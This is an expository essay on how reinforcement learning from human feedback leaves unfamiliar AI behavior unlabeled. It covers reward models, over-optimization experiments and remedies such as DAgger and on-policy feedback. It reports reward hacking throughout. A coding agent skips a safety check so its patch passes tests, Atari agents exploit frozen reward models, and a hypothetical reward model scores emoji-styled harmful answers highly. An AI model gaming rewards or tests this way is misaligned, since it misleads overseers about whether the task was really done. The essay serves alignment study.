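# Human Feedback and the AI Behaviors It Does Not Cover

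## How human feedback trains AI systems and what it leaves unlabeled

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behavior. Developers use it when they cannot write down exactly what they want, such as what makes an answer helpful or a summary good. People compare examples of the system's behavior, and a second model learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the system to produce behavior that the second model rates highly. The method works best when people have judged behavior similar to what the system ends up producing, which may not be the case.

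*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) uses a repair to Sympy, a Python mathematics library, to show how a wrong repair can look right. Sympy rejects points in the plane that have an imaginary coordinate. Because of a bug, it also rejected ordinary points such as (1, 2) whenever a setting called "evaluate" was off. The library's developers corrected the faulty check for imaginary numbers. CodeStory, a coding agent (an AI system that edits and runs software by itself), instead made the program skip the check whenever the setting was off. Its repair passed the official tests because Sympy now accepted the ordinary points, but with the setting off, Sympy also accepted points with imaginary coordinates.

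Suppose a company trains a coding agent on the verdicts of human graders who have seen only ordinary attempts to fix a faulty line, some successful and some not. The agent has then had no feedback on whether switching off a safety check is acceptable. A model fitted to the graders' verdicts has to extrapolate, and it may well rate a short patch highly if it makes the error message go away. This is a mild example, because human programmers switch off checks too, but an agent with enough practice might find repairs that no programmer would have thought of.

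### From demonstrations to rewards

A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses what to do or say, and training changes this rule. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) defines a policy as a mapping from everything the system has done and observed so far to a probability for each possible next action. For a language model, this history is the text so far, and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

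The simplest training method is imitation. A person performs the task, and the record of it, such as a written answer, a corrected program or a sequence of joystick movements, is called a demonstration. Training makes the policy more likely to produce each step of the demonstration. Leike and colleagues point out that even a perfect imitator can only perform as well as its source, and when imitators do better, it is typically by being faster and more consistent.

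Judging a behavior is often less work than producing it. In a preference comparison, a person sees two behaviors and picks the better one, without needing to be able to produce either. The leading companies still use human comparisons. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 lists "preference selection" among the jobs that paid workers do to improve its models.

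People cannot compare every response a system produces in training, so developers fit a reward model, which scores behavior in a person's place. It is usually a language model with its last layer changed to output a single number. The link between scores and verdicts is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If the reward model gives response A the score a and response B the score b, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

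P(A preferred to B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

If a = 2 and b = 1, the formula gives 1 / (1 + e^(−1)), or about 0.73, so the model predicts that A wins 73% of such comparisons. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that only the difference between the scores counts, so scores of 12 and 11 would give the same prediction. Fitting the model means adjusting its scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Each comparison carries a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's choice. Here the penalty is 0.31 if the person chose A and 1.31 if the person chose B, and the larger penalty leads to a larger adjustment of the scores.

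A human comparison of responses A and B does little to constrain the reward model's score for a response C that resembles neither. The model still outputs a score for C, with no indication that it is less constrained than the scores for A and B.

The last step is reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. The policy produces responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which is normally the policy as it stood after imitation. This KL penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure the departure. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy, averaged over responses the new policy produces. Training maximizes the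 score minus β times this divergence, where β sets how strict the penalty is.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents imitation, reward modeling and reinforcement learning as the standard RLHF pipeline, but adds that production teams rarely run it as a single pass and instead keep updating the preference data and reward models. Describing RLHF as one fixed set of labels and one long training run is therefore a simplification, but it helps show where problems start.

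Reward hacking occurs when a system earns high measured reward without doing what its designers wanted. Lambert gives the example of long, confident answers that score well but are no more helpful than short ones. Researchers express the loss as regret, which is how much worse a policy does on the true goal than the best available policy. A reward model with low average error on its training comparisons can still lead to a policy with high regret.

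### What a verifiable reward changes

For some tasks, developers can replace the reward model with a verifiable reward, which comes from an automatic check such as a unit test (a small program that tests one piece of code), a comparison with a known answer or a proof checker. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names mathematics and coding as the usual domains. The check runs on whatever the system produced, so a correct proof by a method nobody has seen gets the same reward as a textbook proof. In Go, the rules determine who wins, so a move doesn't need human approval. Leike and colleagues describe Move 37, which the program AlphaGo played in 2016, as a move that no human would have recommended.

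But a check covers only what its writers thought to test. Wang and colleagues generated new tests for agents' patches that had passed the official tests on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues, and compared each patch with the developers' fix. On average, 29.6% of the patches behaved differently from that fix. Not every difference is an error, and when the researchers inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand, they could call only 28.6% certainly incorrect. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) also distinguishes differences from errors, since someone still has to judge each discrepancy against the requirements in the issue.

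Tests leave a good deal of a program's behavior unjudged, whether agents or human developers wrote the code. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) examined 3,559 pieces of agent-written code that the tests did not require. Undoing each one changed the program's behavior in 89% of cases, compared with 84% for code by human developers that the tests did not require.

Developers can also tie an automatic reward too closely to what people did. *SWE-RL* (2025) rewarded a coding model for how closely the text of its patch matched the human one. The paper acknowledges that this may keep the model from exploring different fixes that work equally well. For tasks without a right answer, some developers write a rubric, a list of criteria, and have a language model apply it. That model is then the judge (the person or model whose verdict supplies the reward), and the training depends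 heavily on how good the judge is.

### Three gaps

A behavior can fall outside human feedback in three ways. The demonstration gap covers behavior that people cannot perform and so cannot demonstrate. The labeling gap covers behavior that no one has judged, whether or not anyone could. The judgment gap covers behavior that someone judged without being able to tell whether it was good, so the data contain a label that deserves little trust.

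In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated one-legged robot to do a backflip. A person could not demonstrate the flip, because that would mean choosing the right force at every joint at every moment for a body quite unlike a human one. But anyone who watches two short clips of the robot can see which looks more like a backflip, and the researchers used these comparisons to train it. People could therefore supply the missing labels once they looked at what the robot was doing.

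The CodeStory patch is nearly the reverse. Any competent programmer could have written it, so there is no demonstration gap. The imaginary company has a labeling gap because its graders never saw a fix of that kind. Showing them the patch might not be enough. Wang and colleagues report that they could not tell whether it was correct by comparing it with the developers' version, and had to look up how two other functions in the library worked. A hurried grader might approve the patch after seeing that the error is gone and the tests pass, which would turn the labeling gap into a judgment gap.

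Leike and colleagues list harder cases, such as machine code, a corporate network, and a new gene in an ecosystem, where the effects appear only after a delay. They doubt that unaided people can give any useful feedback on such things. Collecting more labels helps when labels are missing, but when people can't judge the behavior reliably, it may only add more mistakes to the data.

Here, unfamiliar behavior means behavior that people do not already perform and that rarely appears in the labeled data. Coverage means the share of a policy's possible behavior that has a counterpart in those data.

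### Why search leaves the labeled data behind

Imitation keeps a system's behavior close to the human examples it is trained on. The policy does best when it gives each response the probability that response has among the examples, so it gains nothing from a response that no person gave. An imitator still makes mistakes and may end up in situations its examples did not include, but training does not reward it for reaching them.

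Reinforcement learning scores the system's own attempts, so it can reward a response that no person ever gave. Suppose the policy starts with a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing an odd kind of repair. In a million attempts, the repair turns up about a hundred times. If the reward model scores it above the alternatives, training makes it more common, so it earns reward more often.

A KL penalty limits this process, though perhaps less than one would expect. Under the penalty, the best possible policy gives each response a probability proportional to its old probability times e^(score/β). If β is 0.1 and the odd repair scores one point higher than everything else, its odds grow by a factor of e^10, about 22,000, and its probability rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 69%. The Bradley–Terry example above had the same one-point margin, which gave A a predicted 73% chance of winning a comparison. A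 fairly weak prediction about a repair that no one has labeled can therefore become the agent's usual way of working.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) describes how a language model's reward scores keep rising during training while the quality that people see stalls or falls. The reward model learns from replies that the policy gave before reinforcement learning began, and the policy's replies become less like those as training goes on. The paper shows that if the reward model cannot match human judgment exactly, even unlimited comparisons of the early replies may fail to lead to the best policy. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) mentions that the problem can arise with styles, lengths and formats that were merely rare in the comparison data, as well as with outright loopholes.

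Training may not move a policy far from its labeled data. It can reinforce only the responses the policy tries, and the policy may never try a very unlikely one. The arithmetic shows that a policy can leave its labeled data quickly, but only evidence from real systems can show how often this happens and whether those systems then behave in ways that people do not.

### Four views and the questions that divide them

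There are four main views of what to do about unfamiliar behavior:

1. Collect feedback on what the system actually does, by gathering judgments of the current policy's own behavior (on-policy feedback) and, where possible, choosing the examples from which each judgment teaches the most (active querying).
2. Help the judges, for instance through debate, a training method in which two AI systems argue before a judge who rewards the winner.
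3. Keep the system close to behavior that people perform or whose results they can foresee, with a KL penalty or some stricter limit.
4. Rely on what familiar cases teach, in the expectation that a system which has learned what people want there will apply it correctly elsewhere.

A developer can combine these approaches. The 2018 proposal by Leike and colleagues includes feedback during training, AI assistants for the evaluators, constraints that block dangerous actions, and reward models that generalize well. Researchers disagree about which of these developers can rely on, and much of the disagreement depends on three questions of fact.

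The case for keeping AI systems close to familiar behavior depends on three questions. The first is what the feedback data contain. If they already include plenty of strange behavior, the unlabeled region is smaller than the story of the coding agent suggests, and relying on familiar cases looks less risky. The second is how often training leads systems to do things humans don't. Keeping them close to familiar behavior sacrifices little if this is rare, but a lot if it is common and produces results like Move 37. The third is whether people can judge unfamiliar behavior once they see it. Clips were enough for them to judge the backflip. Where people can't judge the behavior, they need help before their labels are worth collecting.

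## Why an accurate reward model can still reward bad behavior

Before developers train a policy on a reward model, they usually test the reward model on human comparisons held out from its training data, counting how often it picks the response that the person picked. These comparisons come from the same pool as the training data, so they contain the same kinds of behavior in the same proportions. If a strategy hardly appears in the pool, the model can be completely wrong about it and still do well on the test.

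Suppose a coding agent can try to fix a certain kind of bug with strategy A, B or C. A is decent and B is better. C, which the graders have rarely seen, removes the error message but breaks something else.

| Strategy | Share of labels | True value | Model's score | Share × error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| B | 39.5% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.5% | 0 | 1 | 0.005 |

The model's average error is 0.005, or 0.625% of the true values' range of 0.8. Across the labels, its scores correlate at about 0.78 with the true values. If graders compared repairs drawn at random from this pool, the model would correctly rank about 98% of the pairs that involve two different strategies. Yet a policy that maximizes the score always chooses C, which gives it a regret of 1 on a scale from 0 for the best available policy to 1 for the worst.

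The average weights the error on C by C's tiny share of the labels, but maximization depends only on which score is highest. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a similar example, in which an output that the system originally produces 2% of the time earns the highest reward because of a spurious feature.

### How small the error has to be

In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Lukas Fluri, Leon Lang and colleagues (2025) call this combination of low training error and high regret "error-regret mismatch" and ask which data distributions rule it out. A data distribution here is the share of the data that falls on each state-action pair, which is a situation and something the system might do in it. For a chatbot, the pair is a prompt and a reply.

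Their definition of safety uses two numbers: ε, the largest average error the developer will accept in the reward model, and L, a limit that the policy's regret must stay below. The error is the one in the example, scaled by the range of true rewards. A data distribution is safe if every reward model with an average error of at most ε leads only to policies with regret below L. This is a demanding standard because a single reward model that meets the error limit but leads to a bad policy makes the distribution unsafe, however unlikely training is to produce that model.

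Theorem 3.1 in the paper shows that if every state-action pair has some share of the data, however small, then for any L above zero, a small enough ε makes the distribution safe. Lowering the permitted average error also lowers the permitted error on each pair, until the policies that score best under the model are close enough to the best under the true reward. In the example, the model has to overrate C by 0.8 points for C to tie with B. That mistake alone adds 0.005 to the scaled average error, so any limit below 0.005 would rule it out.

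Proposition 3.2 gives a general bound. The distribution is safe if

ε < (1 − γ)/√2 × (range of J / range of R) × (smallest share in the data) × L

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count. The range of R is the gap between the highest and lowest reward for a single step, and the range of J is the gap between the total returns of the best and worst policies. For a single choice, like the choice between A, B and C, these terms cancel and leave the smallest share times L, divided by √2. With L = 1, this is about 0.0035, a little stricter than the actual threshold of 0.005. Fluri and colleagues also prove that the bound is tight up to a factor of √2, so a better proof could improve it by at most that factor.

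The bound is impractical because the smallest share is so small. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10^47 possible replies that are ten tokens long. In any dataset, the rarest of these replies has a share of at most 1 in 10^47. The bound requires an average error smaller than that, which no developer could achieve by collecting labels.

A developer is more likely to choose an acceptable error, ε, first and then ask whether the data are good enough. Proposition 3.3 shows that the data distribution is unsafe if some policy has regret of at least L and its behavior makes up less than ε of the data. The proof constructs a reward model that gives this behavior a very high score and matches the true reward everywhere else. In the example, always choosing C has a regret of 1 and C makes up 0.005 of the labels, so the data are unsafe for an error limit of 0.00625.

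Fluri and colleagues illustrate this with a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. Its reward model has learned to score refusals highly and harmful answers poorly. But harmful answers can be written in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Hardly any training examples use that style, so the model could score harmful answers written that way highly with almost no increase in its training error.

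Adding some cat-emoji answers to the data may not be enough, as Corollary 3.4 shows. Suppose there are at least 1/ε bad policies, and no two of them ever do the same thing in the same situation. Their shares of the data sum to at most 1, so at least one policy must have a share of ε or less. With an error limit of 1%, a hundred such policies are enough to make every possible data distribution unsafe. For a chatbot, a hundred harmful styles doesn't seem like many, given all the languages, codes and spellings it can use. But the corollary holds ε fixed, and a developer who can lower the average error raises the number of bad policies needed.

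These results concern error in the scores themselves, but RLHF learns from comparisons. Fluri and colleagues prove separately that, with comparisons and a KL penalty, the data are still unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad response that the reference policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. Comparisons may even make the problem worse. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted chance that a response wins cannot exceed 1. Once a rare response scores high enough that it is predicted to win nearly every comparison, raising its score further adds almost nothing to the error in predicted choices, but the higher score can offset a larger KL penalty.

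For training without such a penalty, the paper also derives an exact test, a list of linear inequalities that the shares must satisfy. In the example with L = 1, one inequality requires C's share to exceed ε. Writing down the full list requires knowing the true rewards, which the developer was trying to learn.

### Measuring coverage

The coverage coefficient measures how far a policy's behavior has moved from the data. It is the largest ratio, across all responses, of a response's probability under the policy to its probability in the data. In the example, the coefficient is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, for a policy that always chooses A, about 2.5 for one that always chooses B, and 1/0.005, or 200, for one that always chooses C.

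A reward model's average error on what the policy does is at most its average error on the data multiplied by the coefficient. For C, this limit is 0.00625 × 200 = 1.25, which equals the scaled error on C.

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) use this idea to compare two ways of training on a fixed set of human comparisons. The first, offline preference optimization, trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Its best-known version, direct preference optimization (DPO), has no separate reward model and makes preferred responses more likely relative to rejected ones. The second, which they call online RLHF, is the usual pipeline with a reward model. "Online" here means that the policy generates new responses during training, which the reward model scores without any new human feedback.

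DPO needs global coverage, which means that the coefficient has an upper limit for every possible policy. Song and colleagues show why with an example of three possible responses, one of which the reference policy never gives, so it never appears in the comparisons. DPO's training objective depends only on the probabilities of responses in the comparisons. A policy can therefore fit the data almost perfectly while slightly lowering the probabilities of the two familiar responses and moving the leftover probability to the response that nobody has judged. Because the reference policy never gives that response, the KL divergence becomes infinite, and so does the policy's shortfall on the goal that DPO was meant to optimize.

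Online RLHF computes its KL penalty on the policy's current responses, so the penalty applies as soon as the policy starts giving the missing response. Song and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores never exceed R′ in size, the trained policy's divergence from the reference policy is at most 2R′/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. The data then need to cover only policies within that bound. The remaining shortfall is at most proportional to the coverage coefficient for those policies times the reward model's root-mean-square error.

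A "nearby" policy can still behave very differently from the reference policy. In the example, if the reference policy chooses A, B and C as often as they appear in the labels, a policy that always chooses C has a divergence of ln 200, or about 5.3, from it. With scores of at most 1 and β = 0.1, the theorem's limit is 20, so the always-C policy counts as nearby. The coefficient for nearby policies is therefore 200, the same as for all policies.

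The guarantee also requires the reward model's scores to have a small squared error, but the usual test measures how often the model picks the correct response in a pair. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proves that either the squared error or the pairwise error can be small while the other is not. High accuracy on held-out comparisons therefore doesn't show that the guarantee applies.

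Song and colleagues tested part of their explanation by adding what DPO lacks, a KL penalty computed on fresh, unlabeled responses from the policy being trained. With GPT-4 as the judge, this raised the win rate on a summarization task from 42.2% to 46.4% for a 1.4-billion-parameter model and from 44.4% to 50.5% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model. The trained policies also stayed closer to the reference policy. Collecting new comparisons from the current policy improves coverage more directly. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that each round can make the next one more informative.

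### What happens when policies train against a fixed model

The theorems show that a mismatch is possible. Experiments from 2018 onward show that it happens, although not every time.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine video games without giving them access to the score. Their reward model learned from comparisons between clips of about 1.7 seconds, and in most runs a program made these comparisons using the true score, in place of a human judge. Normally the agent and the reward model trained together. To test the reward model alone, the researchers froze the finished model from a successful run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

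Ibarz and colleagues froze finished reward models and used them to train new agents from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained the normal way, with a reward model that was still being updated. They did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The reward that the frozen model predicted kept rising while the actual game score collapsed. The labels came from the first agents' behavior, and the new agents found loopholes that those labels did not cover. Ibarz and colleagues saw lasting reward hacking only when they stopped updating the model with new feedback. Leike and colleagues reprinted a graph of one of these results in their 2018 proposal and called the question of whether developers can overcome such gaming in practice "possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling."

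Four years later, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller "proxy" reward models on those labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

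They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy unchanged, draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the change in gold reward:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and the method, and this β is not the one that sets the strictness of the KL penalty. Roughly, α sets how fast true reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n, true reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for instance, it would peak at d = 2.5 and return to its starting level at d = 5. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = e^(α/β − 1). In both cases, the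 proxy score keeps rising past the peak.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after looking at values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they checked it at values up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. Training on more comparisons generally helped, though with fewer than about 2,000 the proxies barely beat chance.

Gao and colleagues think this fall in true reward comes mainly from responses outside the proxy's training distribution. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for instance, the proxy would keep rewarding length past the point where it helps. Random mistakes alone would not produce such a fall. If the proxy's errors were normally distributed noise, unrelated to the true reward, choosing high-scoring responses would still raise the true reward. With as much variance in the noise as in the true reward, half of each increase in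 the score would be real.

Dai, Chen and colleagues tested this explanation more directly in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). They sorted the responses that a policy gave during reinforcement learning by whether they resembled the reward model's training data. A response counted as unsupported if it contained even one token that had no probability in that context under the training data. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons between supported responses, about as often as on its ordinary test set. For unsupported responses, agreement was 58.1%, compared with 50% for random guessing. Unsupported responses also became more common as training went on.

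A gold model may make mistakes similar to the proxy's. Lambert, in *Over Optimization*, describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a real preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of the models. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. This method avoids an artificial judge, but because both halves came from the same dataset, the two models could share errors that the comparison would miss.

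The same pattern appears in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the over-optimization formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and related methods, with GPT-4's verdicts in place of gold reward. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model that learned only from an expert model's numerical scores. The policy over-optimized it within 200 training steps in every round, even after updates had corrected the reward model. A reward model that also learned from the expert's written feedback was considerably more robust.

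Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the best attainable gain grows roughly with √min(log M, K), where M is the number of labeled comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. In their mathematical model, each response's true value is an independent draw from a bell curve, and the comparisons provide no information about other responses. A policy can therefore beat the average only by choosing among the compared responses, and the best of many draws improves very slowly with the number of draws.

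Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gain depends on M, the number of comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and values of M from 600 to 300,000. For their smallest reward model, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 99.0% for log M and 57% for a straight line in M. If the square-root formula is right and K is not the limit, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the attainable gain by a factor of only about 1.4. They have not yet tested this with human judges.

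### Whether the worst case is a fair guide

The main objection to the theorems is that they describe the worst reward model within the error limit, and training doesn't produce the worst one. Neural networks often do well on inputs that their training data barely cover. A network that has learned to penalize bomb instructions in twenty languages may also penalize them when they include cat emojis. The fourth view relies on this possibility.

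Fluri and colleagues largely accept this objection. They expect reward learning with neural networks to do better than the worst case, and they leave open how many of the failures seen in practice happen for this reason. Their definition ignores how likely a bad reward model is because they see no tractable way to calculate that probability for real training methods. They describe their results as weak evidence that current alignment techniques are not mature enough for high-stakes use. They reply that developers should have some minimal guarantee when an AI system could do real harm, and that usually doing better than the worst case does not provide one.

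The experiments give the objection some support. In six of the nine Atari games, the frozen reward model did not cause the collapse seen in the other three, and an accuracy of 58% on unsupported responses is poor but better than chance. True reward also does not have to rise and then fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every response by the same amount still ranks them perfectly, so choosing the highest score does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favor the behavior that optimization seeks out. If C were truly worth 1 and the model gave it 0, the error would be just as large, but the policy would choose B and merely miss an opportunity.

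A reward model's accuracy partly predicts how good the resulting policy will be. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on data with different amounts of label noise and used each in turn as the gold standard for the others. More accurate models generally led to better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning, but models of similar accuracy could lead to quite different results. Measuring accuracy on responses from the policy's starting model did not consistently improve the prediction, possibly because optimization moves the policy away from that model.

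An accurate reward model is most likely to be good enough when there are only a few rare strategies to worry about. Suppose it has a 1% chance of badly overrating any particular one. If training can reach only one such strategy, the developer will probably be fine. If training can reach 160 and the mistakes are independent, the chance that the model overrates at least one is about 80%, and reinforcement learning tends to amplify whichever strategy scores highest. Assuming independence probably makes this estimate too high, since a network that judges one odd style correctly is likely to judge similar styles correctly too.

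## First view: collect feedback on what the system actually does

In the example of the three repair strategies, the reward model overrated C because graders had hardly seen it. C made up 0.5% of the labels, so if graders compared repairs drawn at random, only about one comparison in 100 would compare C with A or B. Suppose reinforcement learning then raises C's share to half of the agent's repairs, and the company collects 100 new comparisons. About 50 of them will compare C with A or B. If the graders can see that C breaks the program, the reward model soon stops overrating it, and further training makes the agent use it less.

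On this view, the gap in human feedback is a sampling problem. No reward model can be accurate about everything a policy might do, but it may only need to be accurate about what the policy does now. A bad strategy can't dominate a policy's behavior without becoming common, and once it is common, it will appear in the samples people review. So the developer should keep collecting human feedback on the current policy's behavior.

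### Imitation with corrections

Plain imitation has the same problem. A driver who stays in the middle of the road never demonstrates how to get back from the edge. A system that copies the driver will eventually drift a little, see the road from an angle that no demonstration contained, and probably make a worse mistake there.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, work out how bad this can get. Suppose a task takes T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1, and in situations the expert encountered, the imitator picks a different action with probability ε. (Here ε is an error rate per step, not the limit on a reward model's error from the previous section.) The imitator's total loss can then exceed the expert's by up to T²ε, because at each of the T steps there is a chance ε of a first mistake, after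 which the imitator may do badly for all the remaining steps, which can number nearly T.

With a 1% error rate over 100 steps, the bound is 100² × 0.01 = 100, which allows a mistake at every step. Actual tasks can produce fewer mistakes. In one example that Ross and colleagues cite, a system predicts each item in a sequence from the item before it. By their formula, the same error rate leads to about 29 mistakes on average, compared with one if mistakes had no effect on later steps.

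Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The expert performs the task, and a first policy learns to copy the recorded actions.
2. The policy performs the task itself, and the developer records the situations it gets into.
3. The expert gives the action that they would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The developer adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole set.
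5. The developer repeats steps 2 to 4 and keeps the policy that does best in validation.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains that in step 3 the expert in effect checks whether they agree with the learner's action and corrects it if they don't. The expert can also take over some of the time in step 2, because otherwise a poor early policy may fill the data with situations a better policy would never get into.

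After enough rounds, DAgger's extra cost is at most uTε plus a term that does not grow with T. The error rate ε now refers to situations the policy itself reaches. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterward. With u = 1, a 1% error rate over 100 steps makes uTε equal to 1, compared with a bound of 100 for plain imitation. Doubling the length of the task doubles uTε but quadruples the bound for plain imitation.

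The improvement depends on u. If the expert could get back on course within a few steps, u is small. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u may be as large as T, and the guarantee is no better than before.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space. Policies that only copied a person's steering from demonstration laps kept falling off, and more laps did not help, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained no recoveries. With DAgger, the policy almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15.

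In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. Policies trained to imitate it often got stuck against obstacles because no demonstration included that position. Early DAgger policies got stuck too, but the expert then supplied the right action, and later policies learned to get free.

In both games, the expert already knew what to do in the missing situations. DAgger fills this kind of labeling gap, but it needs an expert who can name the right action, so it does not help with behavior that nobody can perform.

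### Comparisons during training

Christiano and colleagues replaced the expert's corrections with comparisons. In their 2017 experiments, the steps of RLHF ran at the same time. While the policy trained on the reward model's scores, a person kept comparing pairs of clips from the policy's recent behavior, and the reward model kept learning from those comparisons.

The clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors usually answered in three to five seconds. They could also call a pair a tie. If they said they couldn't tell, the researchers left the pair out of the data. This keeps guesses out of the labels, but it also excludes behavior that people find hard to judge.

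In the simulated robotics tasks, the researchers collected a quarter of the comparisons from an untrained policy and the rest at a decreasing rate as training went on. In the Atari games, they trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels, so that older behavior would not outweigh the new.

People judged less than 1% of the agents' interactions with their environments. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 comparisons per game, were more mixed. In Qbert, the agent trained on human feedback never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing about $25.

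The researchers taught a simulated robot to do backflips with 900 comparisons in less than an hour. It learned to flip, land upright and flip again. The researchers answered these comparisons themselves, so the result doesn't show that contractors could have taught the same skill. With 800 comparisons, they taught another simulated robot to run forward on one leg.

They also tested collecting all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It played extremely long rallies that repeated the same moves. A program with access to the true score supplied the labels, so human error can't explain this. It probably happened because early agents mostly lost points, so the reward model learned much more from their clips about losing than about winning. A year later, Ibarz and colleagues' frozen reward models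 failed in a similar way.

### How quickly new labels help

Kim and colleagues calculate how many labels a developer can save by sampling from the current policy. They compare two ways of running DPO, which trains a policy directly on comparisons. The offline version collects every comparison from the starting policy. The on-policy version collects a batch, updates the policy, and collects the next batch from the updated policy.

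Let G measure how badly the starting policy's responses can represent those of the best policy. It is a refinement of the coverage coefficient, and it is large when the best policy relies on responses that the starting policy rarely gives. Let R limit how far apart the two policies' parameters can be, and let δ be the error that the developer will accept in the learned parameters. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the number of labels needed is

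Offline: at least G/δ²

On-policy: the larger of R²/δ² and G × ln(R/δ)

With G = 10,000, R = 5 and δ = 0.1, this gives 1,000,000 labels offline and about 39,000 on-policy. The missing constants can be large, so these figures are not predictions for a real system. On-policy collection needs fewer labels because the first batch moves the policy toward the best one, so the next batch contains more of the responses that matter, while each new offline comparison is as uninformative as the first.

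The calculation also shows that even with on-policy sampling, every batch needs at least about G comparisons, including the first batch, which comes from the starting policy. If that policy gives an important response once in a million tries, people have to look at about a million responses before learning gets going. The theory also assumes that the judges' choices follow the true preferences. If they don't, as Kim and colleagues point out, the policy ends up with whatever preferences the judges express.

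### Choosing what to ask about

Christiano and colleagues also tried active querying, or choosing which behaviors to show people. They trained an ensemble of three reward models, each on a different random sample of the comparisons. The program started with ten candidate pairs of clips for every pair that a person would judge, and prioritized those on which the models' predictions differed most. A pair was good to ask about if the models gave the first clip a 90%, 50% and 10% chance of being preferred, but not if all three gave it 50%, because then their predictions agreed that the clips were about equally good.

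On some tasks, this method did worse than choosing at random. Christiano and colleagues call it a crude approximation and would have preferred to estimate how much each answer would improve the final result. Even when it works, it can only choose among clips of what the policy has already done.

ReQueST, a method proposed in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy et al., 2019), removes that restriction. It first learns a model of the environment that predicts what will happen after each action. It then uses this model to construct imaginary sequences of behavior, which a person evaluates before the agent acts on what it has learned. The method looks for sequences on which the predictions of an ensemble of reward models differ, sequences unlike anything labeled so far, and sequences with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.

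Asking about the behavior with the highest predicted reward is a direct way to look for reward hacking. In the repair example, a search for the highest-scoring repair would find C immediately, and a grader could reject it before the agent relied on it. Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users on a navigation task and a car-racing game, where the reward model learned to recognize unsafe states without the agent having to visit them. But the method depends on its model of the environment. A developer can probably build one for a racing game, but predicting what an unusual command will do to a company's network is much harder.

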